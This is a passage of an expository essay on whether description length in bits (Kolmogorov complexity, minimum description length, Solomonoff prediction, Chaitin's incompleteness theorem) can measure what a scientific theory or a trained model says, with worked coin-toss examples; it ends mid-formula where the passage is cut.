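# Description length as a measure of what a theory or a learned model says

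## What does it mean to measure a theory or a model in bits?

The description length of an object, such as a data file, a scientific theory or a trained neural network, is the number of bits it takes to state that object in a fixed code or language. Claude Shannon founded information theory on the bit in 1948. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently connected information with the length of computer programs. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned description length into a rule for choosing between statistical models. Machine-learning researchers now use description length to compare models and to estimate how much a network has learned from its training data.

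None of these numbers obviously measures the content of a theory, meaning what it asserts about its subject as distinct from the words, axioms or weights that express it. Shannon thought that his did not. He wrote that messages often have meaning, but that their meaning is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) discusses this remark alongside Kolmogorov's reason for wanting a different measure. Shannon's theory measures the information from a source that picks from a known set of messages, so a source with only two messages conveys at most 1 bit per pick, even if each message is a whole book. Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in an individual book. His examples were a novel and the translation of a novel relative to the original.

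### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. Suppose there are four messages, with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so someone who reads from left to right always knows where each one ends. For example, 0111100 can only be read as 0, 111, 10, 0. A code with this property is called a prefix code. Once 0 is a codeword in a prefix code, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all strings of any given length. Kraft's inequality gives the exact limit on how short the codewords can be. A prefix code with word lengths l₁, l₂, … exists if and only if the fractions 2^(−l₁), 2^(−l₂), … add up to no more than 1. In the example, the fractions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1, so no codeword can be added without lengthening another.

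We can treat these fractions as probabilities. A word of length l takes the share 2^(−l) of the budget, so an outcome with the share p gets a word of −log₂ p bits. If the four messages actually occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code averages 1.75 bits per message, and no prefix code does better. Words of equal length would take 2 bits. More generally, Shannon proved that the best achievable average lies between the entropy of the source (the average of −log₂ p over its outcomes) and the entropy plus one bit.

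An outcome's ideal code length is a whole number of bits only when its probability is a power of two. An outcome of probability 0.9, for example, has an ideal length of 0.152 bits, which can't be sent on its own as a fraction of a binary digit. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains in a review of these methods that fractional lengths are still usable, because arithmetic coding encodes a long sequence in one go and comes close to the ideal total. So any theory that assigns probabilities to data also gives a code for the data, and the better its predictions, the shorter the code.

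### The shortest program

Kolmogorov defined description length without using probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The program has to contain little more than the number 10,000. A similarly short program prints the first n binary digits of π, although they look random.

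Most strings are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string outputs it. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. A sequence of fair coin tosses is therefore almost certainly incompressible.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, where y does not count toward the program's length. If y is a copy of x with every 0 and 1 swapped, K(x|y) is tiny even when K(x) is large. These values depend on the reference machine, which is the language or universal computer that runs the programs. But changing the machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

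Unfortunately no program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then a short routine could take a number m, go through the strings in order, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. The routine needs some fixed number c of bits for its own text and about 2 log₂ m bits to state m in a prefix code. It would therefore print, at a cost of 2 log₂ m + c bits, a string that by construction has no program shorter than m bits. For large m that is a contradiction. (The argument is a cousin of the Berry paradox about "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", which is itself a description in fewer than twenty words.)

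We can only find an upper bound on K. A file compressed with gzip, together with a fixed decompressor, forms a program that prints the file, so K is at most the length of that program. K can be far smaller. A short program can compute the digits of π, but a general-purpose compressor leaves them at about their full length, because it works by shortening repeated stretches and the digits contain hardly any. A longer search can lower the bound, but Grünwald and Vitányi stress that there is in general no way to tell whether the current bound is close to the true value. Someone who calls one theory simpler than another because its description is shorter has therefore compared two upper bounds, and the true values may be in the opposite order.

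### Paying for the theory and for the data

Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) rule uses a two-part description instead of seeking the single shortest program. The first part describes a model M in L(M) bits. The second part describes the data D in L(D|M) bits, using the code that the model supplies. The rule selects the model with the smallest total, L(M) + L(D|M), so it favors a more complicated model only if the model shortens the description of the data by more than its own extra length.

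Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. The simplest two-part code in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses a list of nine candidate codes. The sender first gives the number of the best one and then encodes the data with it. Here, each candidate corresponds to a coin whose probability of heads, p, is 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Naming one of the nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Under the fair-coin theory, p = 0.5, every toss takes 1 bit. Under p = 0.9, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail takes 3.322, and under p = 0.1 these two lengths are swapped.

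| Theory | Bits to name it | Bits for the 1,000 tosses | Bits saved on the tosses, against the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| p = 0.9 | 3.2 | 469 | 531 |
| p = 0.1 | 3.2 | 3,005 | −2,005 |

MDL correctly picks "p = 0.9". The two theories in the last two rows are equally long to state, but they assert opposite things about the coin. They differ only in the data columns, which depend on how the tosses happened to come up. Had there been 100 heads, "p = 0.1" would have saved the 531 bits and "p = 0.9" would have added 2,005, with no change in what either theory asserts.

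The 3.2 bits also depend on the decision to list nine coins; with a list of a thousand, identifying one coin would take about 10 bits. If p can be any real number, the code must fix a finite precision before L(M) is meaningful. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, a 2023 paper on comparing learned representations, calls the two-part code "intuitive but suboptimal and ambiguous" because it doesn't specify how to encode the parameters. This ambiguity is a minor problem with nine coins, but for a neural network with many millions of weights, L(M) can be almost anything, depending on the precision and the code for the weights.

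The prequential code avoids the decision by never sending the model. Sender and receiver agree on a method of learning from past data, and the sender encodes each item using the probability the method assigns to it given the earlier items. For the coin, a standard method is to predict heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). The first toss takes 1 bit. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the predicted probability of heads is 0.892, and another head takes 0.165 bits, close to the 0.152 bits that someone who knew the bias from the start would need. All 1,000 tosses take about 474 bits. The order of the heads and tails doesn't affect this total, a property of such codes that *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) points out.

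The same procedure works for a network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both already have the inputs of a training set, such as pictures, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. They also share the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Alice encodes a first block of labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train the network on that block, and Alice encodes the next block using the improved predictions. They continue this way through the whole training set. Bob ends up with the same trained network as Alice, although she never sends him any weights.

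To estimate how many bits to attribute to the model, Yang and colleagues take the prequential total and subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same labels. They call the difference the regret, and it serves as L(M). For the coin it is 474 − 469, or about 5 bits, in line with the general result that learning one parameter from N items takes roughly half of log₂ N bits. As they also note, every bit in Alice's message encodes a label, so no separate part of the message describes the model. The regret also fails to distinguish the two coins. A run with 100 heads and 900 tails has the same total and the same regret as a run with 900 heads and 100 tails, although the learner ends up with the opposite belief about the coin.

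### Four quantities under one name

People use "content" or "information" for at least four different quantities, some of which already differ in the coin example. One is the length of the theory's statement, 3.2 bits for each coin on the list. Another is the number of bits the theory saves in describing the data, which is 531 for "p = 0.9" and negative for "p = 0.1". A third is the length of the part of a description that records regularity, leaving out the noise. For the tosses, that part would be the roughly 10 bits that give the number of heads, without the 464 bits that pick out the actual sequence among all those with 900 heads.

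The remaining quantity comes from philosophy and has the best claim to the word. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; German original 1934), Popper defined the empirical content of a statement as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it. A statement that rules out more says more about the world, and a tautology rules out nothing, so it has no empirical content. Popper was wary of turning this into a number. The classes are infinite, so counting their members does not help, and he compared two theories mainly by asking whether one class of falsifiers includes the other. If neither does, he called the theories non-comparable. He argued that putting all statements on one scale requires something arbitrary from outside logic. For example, any numbers for the content of "all adult men are more than two feet high" and "all adult men are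 less than nine feet high" would depend on a choice of scale for height.

Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel calculated the information in a sentence by restricting themselves to very small languages. An example in their *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) is a census of three inhabitants that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible states. The content of a sentence is the set of states it rules out. If every state has equal weight, the amount of information in bits is −log₂ of the share of states the sentence leaves open. "a is a young man and b is a young woman" leaves 4 of the 64 states open, so it carries 4 bits. "a is female" leaves 32 and carries 1 bit. A sentence that rules out a single state carries 0.023 bits.

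"17 × 19 = 323" rules out nothing, so it carries zero bits; the measure doesn't account for how hard it is for a person to work something out. A contradiction rules out every state, so it carries infinite information, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel call it "too informative to be true". The equal weights are also a choice. Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that under equal weights, observed cases tell us nothing about unobserved ones, so anyone who wants to learn from experience needs different weights, which change the number of bits some sentences carry. This problem is close to Popper's worry, and it arises here in a language with only two properties.

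For the coin, this measure gives quite different results from the other three. Taken strictly, "p = 0.9" carries no information in this sense, because it makes some sequences of 1,000 tosses very improbable but rules none out. "Exactly 900 of the tosses are heads" leaves about 2^464 of the 2^1000 sequences open, so it carries about 536 bits, as does "exactly 100 of the tosses are heads".

### Three demands on a measure of content

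Carnap and Bar-Hillel listed the requirements for a measure of information before they proposed one. Three similar requirements are enough to test any of the quantities above.

A measure of a theory's content should be *invariant*, meaning that it gives equivalent theories the same number. For example, it should give the same number to "heads has probability 0.9" and "heads is nine times as likely as tails", which differ only in wording.

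*Separation*: theories that are not equivalent get different numbers.

Under the *order* rule, if one theory implies another, the stronger one never gets the smaller number. The literal length of a statement breaks this rule. "Every toss lands heads" implies "every toss lands heads, except perhaps the 417th", but is shorter.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel require order and derive invariance from it. They get separation only for content as a set: two sentences rule out the same states if and only if they are logically equivalent. They don't require separation of the number, and the number lacks it. For example, "a is male" and "a is female" carry 1 bit each. They require the measure to treat each property the same as its opposite, and that alone makes the two numbers equal. Similarly, any measure that treats heads and tails the same will give "p = 0.9" and "p = 0.1" the same number. A code could break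 the tie by giving theories about heads shorter descriptions, but the difference would then reflect a choice by the code's designer.

It seems right that an amount need not identify the thing it measures, since two different books can have the same number of pages. For many purposes, then, separation is too much to ask. But invariance and separation support different inferences, so it helps to keep track of which one an argument relies on. With invariance, a difference in bit counts shows a difference in content. Inferring equal content from equal bit counts requires separation, and without it, equal counts are no evidence that two theories agree about anything.

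Arguments of this kind come up when researchers try to work out what a trained network represents. A world-model is the set of states and rules of change from which a system derives its predictions about some domain. For a chess program, it might be the positions of the pieces and the way each move changes them. Two researchers studying the same network can propose different world-models, or one can propose a world-model and the other a set of shortcuts. Bits seem to offer a neutral way to choose between these accounts, by favouring the one that is shorter or the one that compresses the network's behaviour better.

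MDL can select the wrong rule when a shorter one fits the training data equally well. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study language models that learn from worked solutions to nested problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic modulo 10. When the model can see the whole solution, it can see the result of an inner step, which may happen to equal the final answer in the training problems. The model can then learn to copy that value instead of computing the answer. The copying rule and the real rule make identical predictions on the training problems, so they save the same number of bits on the data. If the copying rule is also shorter, MDL selects it. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can be perfectly accurate on full solutions drawn from the training distribution and still fail when given one of the subproblems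 alone. To find out which rule the network follows, one can change the text around a subproblem without changing the subproblem itself, and check whether the answer changes.

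## Does the answer depend on the language of description?

When two rules fit the data equally well, MDL selects the shorter one, but which one is shorter can depend on the language. A rule about prime numbers takes a few characters in a programming language with a built-in test for primes and several lines in a language without one. A foundational theorem of algorithmic information theory limits how much the choice of language can change the length of a description. This limit is tight for long strings of data but very loose for theories.

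### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, for example two programming languages, and write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on U. A V-interpreter for U is a string t that makes U behave like V. If U reads t followed by any program p, it outputs whatever V outputs on p. Let K_U(V) be the length of the shortest such string. Then for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V).

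Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives the proof. Let q be a shortest program for x on V, with K_V(x) bits, and let t be the shortest V-interpreter on U, with K_U(V) bits. On U, the string tq prints x, so the shortest program for x on U has at most K_V(x) + K_U(V) bits.

Swapping U and V gives the same bound in the other direction, with K_V(U) as the constant. Neither constant depends on x. (The theorem shares little more than its name with the demand of invariance. It keeps the string fixed and changes the machine, whereas the demand keeps the measure fixed and changes the wording of the theory.)

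Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an explicit constant for the number of extra bits a universal machine U needs to imitate another machine. He numbers all the Turing machines and has U read the number of the machine it should imitate before it reads the program. The input begins with a row of 1s as long as that number, followed by a 0, so that U can tell where the number ends. Imitating a machine whose number has 200 binary digits therefore takes 401 extra bits. Universality alone does not guarantee such a constant. Bédard describes a universal machine that accepts programs only as a row of 1s whose length is the program's number. A 20-bit program becomes a row of more than a million 1s, and the excess keeps growing with the length of the program.

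Lisp and Python don't have this defect, so the lengths of the shortest Lisp and Python programs for any string differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. Bédard grants that the constant may be large but considers it irrelevant for long enough strings.

A comparison of theories, however, depends on the difference between two lengths. Suppose U and V each need a 400-bit interpreter to run the other's programs, and the shortest statements of theories A and B on U take 1,000 and 1,040 bits. On V, A may take as many as 1,400 bits and B as few as 640. A would then be shorter than B by 40 bits on U but longer by 760 bits on V. In general, the gap between two theories can shift by as much as K_U(V) + K_V(U), the sum of the two interpreter lengths. If the gap on one machine is larger than that sum, which is 800 bits here, the same theory is shorter on both machines.

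### A one-bit program for any theory

Müller gives an example in which the shift is about as large as the theorem allows. It uses an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a string s that records a million coin tosses. A second machine, U_bad, prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, U_bad removes the 1 and runs the rest as U_nice would. The shortest program for s is about a million bits long on U_nice and one bit long on U_bad. For every other string, the shortest program is one bit longer on U_bad than on U_nice.

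U_bad is still universal, and the invariance theorem holds. Imitating U_nice on U_bad takes only one bit, but imitating U_bad on U_nice takes about a million, because the interpreter has to contain s. The string s need not be random. If it is the text of a theory, that theory has a one-bit statement on U_bad. By replacing the single entry with a longer table, one can build a universal machine that ranks a given finite list of theories in any chosen order.

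Nelson Goodman made a related point about ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" save the same number of bits on the observations, so the MDL comparison depends only on the lengths of the hypotheses. In English, the green hypothesis is shorter because "grue" needs a definition that mentions t.

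But a language could instead have "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, where a bleen thing is blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so the grue hypothesis would be shorter for them. The gap between the hypotheses is about the length of one definition, and a translator between the languages has to include definitions of the same kind, so a gap like this can't exceed the translator's length.

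### The search for a natural machine

U_bad looks contrived, and Müller tried to turn that impression into a definition, based on the idea that contrived machines are hard to imitate. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it behaves like a machine with that bit built in. If the new machine is also universal, it can read another random bit, and repeating this step gives a random walk among machines. U_bad turns into U_nice as soon as it reads a 1, but U_nice turns into U_bad only after a very long and specific run of bits. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, averaging over all machines with those frequencies as weights would give a measure of complexity that didn't depend on any one machine.

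Müller proved that the walk does not settle. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into the next machine unless all the bits are 0. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃, and so on. A walk that starts at M₁ has a probability of about 0.29 of staying on the chain forever, in which case it never returns to an earlier machine.

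Some smaller collections of machines do have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the collection. Relabelling the outputs of all the machines in any such collection by a fixed reversible rule produces another collection that works just as well. Müller compares this to describing the particles in a box of gas, where one can list either the positions or the velocities first. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction, and for other attempts he argues that the same freedom to rename things will remain.

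His results also show a drawback that neutrality would have. If a collection of machines has stable frequencies and contains, for every machine, a mirror image that outputs 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, then 10111 and 01000 get exactly the same probability. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure treats a property and its opposite symmetrically too, and it loses separation for the same reason.

A more practical approach is to pick a machine that is as small as possible. John Tromp designed binary lambda calculus for this purpose. It is a binary encoding of the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is built from functions applied to other functions. Tromp wanted to make the theory of smallest programs more concrete, as he explained in his remarks on a program he entered in the IOCCC, a contest for obfuscated C code. An interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in binary lambda calculus,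 takes 232 bits. Explicit numbers can also replace the theory's unspecified constants. For example, Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* bounds the complexity of a number n by the length of a particular code for n plus 139 bits.

Translating between real languages takes more than 232 bits. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) presents an interpreter for binary lambda calculus that takes 3,064 bits in the machine code of ordinary PCs. An interpreter for a full-featured version of Lisp, written in binary lambda calculus, takes 163,654 bits. Shorter interpreters may exist, so these figures are only upper bounds, but they are far too large to rule out a 40-bit gap changing sign.

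Smallness also depends on what counts as a basic operation. Müller describes a universal machine that ignores any 0s at the start of its input, so a single 0 is a complete self-interpreter. Nobody would call that machine more natural than Tromp's, but there is no agreement about the serious candidates either. Chaitin used a version of Lisp for his concrete results. *Combinator Golf*, an essay on very short programs, attributes this choice to a misunderstanding of lambda calculus and argues that using Lisp made the results less beautiful.

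*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers a different test, that a natural machine and some reference machine should have short interpreters for each other. The paper is mainly about AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions by averaging over all computable environments, with more weight on those with shorter programs. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. On this machine, a very short program produces an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives no reward forever. AIXI never departs, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such an agent can get stuck with a policy that is right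 a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

The bad machine is also close to the ordinary one. For ε = 0.001, it can imitate the ordinary machine with about 10 extra bits. The number of bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the bad one depends mostly on the complexity of the policy, which is small for "do nothing". Leike and Hutter point out that requiring short interpreters only moves the choice to the reference machine.

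### The choice of machine as a prior

These results matter most for the claim that shorter theories are more likely to be true. Solomonoff's 1964 method of prediction seems to support this claim. It assigns each data sequence the probability that a universal machine fed random bits will produce output beginning with that sequence. Sequences with short programs get high probabilities, and Solomonoff proved that the resulting predictions converge to the true probabilities under quite general conditions.

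Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. He translates Solomonoff's predictors into Bayesian ones, which give each hypothesis a prior weight and update the weights as data come in. The hypotheses are all the *effective* ones, meaning those whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. A Bayesian predictor is reliable if it gives weight to the true hypothesis, whether or not it prefers simple ones. So the proof shows that a predictor that assumes effectiveness is reliable if the world is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that effectiveness is the real inductive assumption, and that appealing to simplicity adds no justification.

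The choice of reference machine is a further assumption. Effectiveness determines which hypotheses get any weight, and the machine determines how much each one gets. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, a hypothesis with complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so a 40-bit advantage means prior odds of about a trillion to one. Another machine can reverse those odds. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the common Bayesian view that a prior expresses inductive assumptions that have no absolute justification. On this view, a list of program lengths has no absolute justification either, because it is such a prior written in bits.

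This criticism does not directly apply to MDL. Sterkenburg notes that MDL applies its notion of complexity to whole families of hypotheses, and that effectiveness is not fundamental to MDL.

### Does the constant fade?

The usual defence of Solomonoff's approach is that enough data make the choice of machine irrelevant. Suppose a predictor averages over many hypotheses, one of which, H, has prior weight w. The average probability of the data is at least w times their probability under H, because the other hypotheses can only add to the sum. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor needs at most −log₂ w bits more than H to encode the data, whatever the data are. If w is 2^(−400), the excess is at most 400 bits, or 0.0004 bits per observation over a million observations.

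Theories that make different predictions benefit in the same way. In the run with 900 heads, "p = 0.9" saves 0.531 bits per toss compared with the fair-coin theory. If the frequency of heads stays the same, this saving offsets even an 800-bit disadvantage after about 1,500 tosses.

This defence works well for prediction, but less well for comparing theories. As more data arrive, the constant becomes small relative to the length of the data, but the statement of a theory doesn't grow. If two theories assign the same probabilities to everything observed, as the green and grue theories of emeralds do until t, they shorten the data equally, and the choice between them depends on the difference in their own lengths at any sample size.

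Even for prediction, the guarantee can start late. Leike and Hutter observe that if the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, nothing ensures that Solomonoff's method makes fewer than m errors. The method is also uncomputable, and no computable substitute can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but their computable approximations don't always do so, which is a problem for anyone who relies on both convergence and approximation.

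Another defence is that fixing the language before seeing the data is enough. This excludes U_bad, because whoever builds it has to know s first. The counting argument for incompressible strings holds for every machine, so any language fixed in advance, however odd, has less than a one in a trillion chance of shortening a record of fair coin tosses by more than 40 bits. If such a language does shorten the data that much, the data almost certainly contain some regularity.

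But fixing the language in advance doesn't settle which theory describes the regularity. Before anyone examines an emerald, one group could fix a language with "green" in it and another a language with "grue". Both would find that the colours of emeralds are far from random, but they would still disagree about which hypothesis is shorter. A fixed language does prevent people from adjusting the code to suit the result, and it lets others check a claim such as "A is shorter than B in Python", but that claim still depends on Python as well as on A and B. Researchers who choose a vocabulary for describing a network's internal states face the same problem.

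### Normalised maximum likelihood

Statisticians have removed one kind of arbitrariness completely. The list of candidate coins in a two-part code depends on how the statistician writes the parameter. Evenly spaced values of p are not evenly spaced in terms of the odds p/(1−p). Normalised maximum likelihood, which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987 and Rissanen later adopted for MDL, needs no list. For a family of hypotheses with parameter θ, it gives the data x the probability

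P(x) = max_θ P_θ(x) / Σ_y max_θ P_θ(y),

where y runs over all possible data sets of the same size as x. The numerator is the probability of x under the member of the family that fits x best. These best-fit probabilities add up to more than 1 over all data sets, since each data set gets to pick its own favourite member, and the denominator scales them back. The code length is

−log₂ max_θ P_θ(x) + log₂ Σ_y max_θ P_θ(y).

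The second term is a penalty for the flexibility of the family, and it is the same for every x.

For two tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the best fit to HH is p = 1 and the best fit to TT is p = 0, and each gives its sequence probability 1. The best fit to HT and TH is p = 1/2, which gives each of them probability 1/4. These four probabilities add up to 2.5, so the penalty is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. For 1,000 tosses the penalty is about 5.3 bits, and the run with 900 heads takes about 474 bits in total, roughly as many as with the prequential code. Writing the bias as odds doesn't change these numbers, because the best fit to each sequence gives it the same probability either way.

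The result does depend on the family. The sum is infinite for some families, such as bell curves whose centre could be anywhere. The statistician then has to restrict the centre to some range, and the width of that range affects the penalty. At the other extreme, a family can consist of "p = 0.9" alone. Its sum is exactly 1 and its penalty is zero, so the run with 900 heads takes 469 bits. The family that contains only "p = 0.1" also has a penalty of zero. Someone who is free to choose the family can therefore give any single hypothesis a penalty of zero, which is one bit less than the hypothesis takes on U_bad.

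## Can a theory be weighed by the length of its axioms?

Even if everyone agreed on one reference machine, so that every theory had a definite length in bits, it would be unclear whether a longer theory implies more. We can check this in mathematics, where we can say exactly what a theory implies. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check, and one theory is at least as strong as another if it proves everything the other proves. In the 1970s Chaitin argued that the number of bits in the axioms limits what a theory can prove, but the theorem he relied on supports a much narrower claim.

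### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A formal theory F that includes basic arithmetic is sound if it proves only true statements. Arithmetic can express facts about programs, so F can express "K(w) > c" for any string w and number c. According to Chaitin's theorem, if F is sound, there is a number c such that F does not prove "K(w) > c" for any w. Only finitely many strings have a complexity of c or less, so nearly all of these statements are true.

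The proof uses a routine like the one used to show that K is uncomputable. A program goes through all possible proofs in F, in order of size, until it finds a proof of a statement of the form "K(w) > c". Then it prints w and halts. Suppose the axioms, the proof checker and the search loop take 5,000 bits. Stating c adds about 2 log₂ c bits, so for c = 6,000 the whole program has about 5,025 bits. If it found a proof, it would print a string w, and K(w) would be at most 5,025. But F is sound, so K(w) would also be more than 6,000. This is a contradiction, so the program never finds a proof, and F proves no statement of the form "K(w) > 6,000". A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, but F cannot prove that it exceeds 6,000.

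The axioms are part of the search program, so a theory with longer axioms may have a higher limit. Chaitin defined the complexity of a theory as the length of the shortest program that lists its axioms. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff state his result in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (2008), the limit is at most the theory's complexity plus a constant that is the same for all theories.

In 1982 Chaitin wrote that he would like to be able to say, more generally, that "ten pounds of axioms" cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. This became the standard reading of Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, according to Raatikainen (1998) in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) turns the slogan into a condition that any way of weighing theories might satisfy or fail: if a sentence weighs more than a theory,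 the theory doesn't prove it. Salehi calls this Chaitin's heuristic principle. It is the same as the demand of order, with a single sentence counting as a theory with one axiom.

### Heavy theorems from light axioms

Program length fails this condition. Even a weak theory of arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for each particular n. If n is a typical number with a million binary digits, a program that prints this sentence needs about a million bits, because the sentence contains n. The axioms take only a few lines. In 1996 Don Fallis made the general point that every theory has infinitely many theorems more complex than its axioms, because it proves infinitely many sentences and only finitely many sentences have a complexity below any given limit. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, use the example of n + 1 = 1 + n and point out that Chaitin had noticed the problem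 himself.

A weaker theory can have more complex axioms than a stronger one. Raatikainen imagines a theory whose axioms are a huge, irregular collection of equations such as 7 = 7 and 90,210 = 90,210, all of which follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself. He adds that, among theories in actual use, the axioms of ZFC, the standard theory of infinite sets, appear simpler than those of primitive recursive arithmetic, a far weaker theory that avoids infinite sets.

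He thinks that the slogan confuses using a sentence with mentioning it. The city of Boston has some 800,000 inhabitants, while the word "Boston" has six letters. "K(0) > 1,000,000" is a short sentence that (falsely) attributes a huge complexity to the number 0, while a long instance of n + 1 = 1 + n attributes no complexity to anything. Chaitin's theorem limits the complexity that a provable sentence can attribute to a string, whereas the slogan is about the complexity of the provable sentence itself. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together. A true sentence "K(w) > c" that spells out w in full contains w, so its own complexity is roughly c or more.

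### What the limit depends on

One could still measure a theory by the limit in Chaitin's theorem rather than by its axioms. This limit, the theory's characteristic constant, is the smallest c for which the theory proves no statement "K(w) > c". Salehi notes that it does satisfy order. If U has a larger constant than T, then U proves some statement "K(w) > c" that T cannot prove, so T does not imply U.

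But the constant does not always distinguish a stronger theory from a weaker one. In a critical 1989 article, Michiel van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength have the same constant. These theories lie between Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. He added that nobody even knew whether ZF had a larger constant than Peano arithmetic.

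Raatikainen explains why the constant is such a poor measure of a theory's strength. He numbers all the machines and, for simplicity, takes the complexity of a string w to be the number of the first machine that prints it. To prove that this complexity is greater than c, a theory has to show that none of the machines up to number c prints w. It can't do this if one of them runs forever and the theory can't prove that it does. The constant therefore depends on the first such machine. Adding an axiom that this machine never halts raises the constant, but adding the same axiom about a later machine doesn't.

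Adding a finite list of such axioms to Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with seven axioms about numbers, raises its constant to that of second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all of ordinary mathematics. One more axiom raises it higher, but the resulting theory can still prove hardly any mathematics.

Which machine comes first also depends on the numbering. For any theory, Raatikainen constructs a numbering that makes the constant zero. Machine number 0 searches for a proof in the theory that some w has complexity greater than 0, and prints w if it finds one. But if machine 0 prints w, w has complexity 0, so a sound theory contains no such proof. The machine has to refer to its own place in the numbering, which a standard theorem about programs allows. If the theory is ZFC, every weaker sound theory down to Robinson arithmetic also has the constant zero under this numbering.

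Raatikainen can also make the constant enormous. He puts the machine that prints the theory's axioms first in the numbering, follows it with machines that obviously print nothing, and only then lists a machine that prints the number 1. The theory can then prove that the number 1 has a complexity as large as he likes, although its own axioms have complexity 1. This is consistent with Chaitin's bound, because the constant depends on the numbering too.

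*Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability* (Raatikainen, 2000) applies the same idea to Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts on random input. Chaitin proved that any theory can determine only finitely many digits of Ω, and many readers took that limit to depend on the theory's complexity. Raatikainen describes a numbering in which the theory has the lowest possible complexity but proves that Ω begins with 0.4999…, with as many nines as desired.

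Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept these constructions but reject the conclusion. They object that the numberings are very unnatural and that few mathematical models exclude every pathological case. They suggest allowing only machines that can imitate any other machine by putting a fixed string in front of its programs. This condition is too weak to help, because U_bad satisfies it if U_nice does. We can also build a similar machine on which the one-bit program 0 searches for a proof that some string has a complexity above one bit. On that machine, the theory can't prove a complexity above one bit for any string.

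The reply about pathological cases is stronger, since a sensible machine may well give sensible numbers, but it only answers the arguments from recoding. On any ordinary machine, the collection of equations is still more complex than the axiom that implies it, and a long instance of n + 1 = 1 + n is still more complex than the general equation.

### Two repairs

Chaitin revised the principle in 1992. In the new version, one may prove a theorem more complex than the axioms, but one cannot do so "and know that one has done this". He also offered a version he considered beyond objection, in which axioms of complexity N can't yield a theorem that a specific object has a complexity much greater than N. Salehi replies that the second version merely restates the incompleteness theorem, and that the first follows from it. Both versions are true, but neither measures the content of a theorem or a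 theory.

Calude and Jürgensen kept the original principle and changed the measure. They replace the complexity of a sentence x with

δ(x) = K(x) − |x|,

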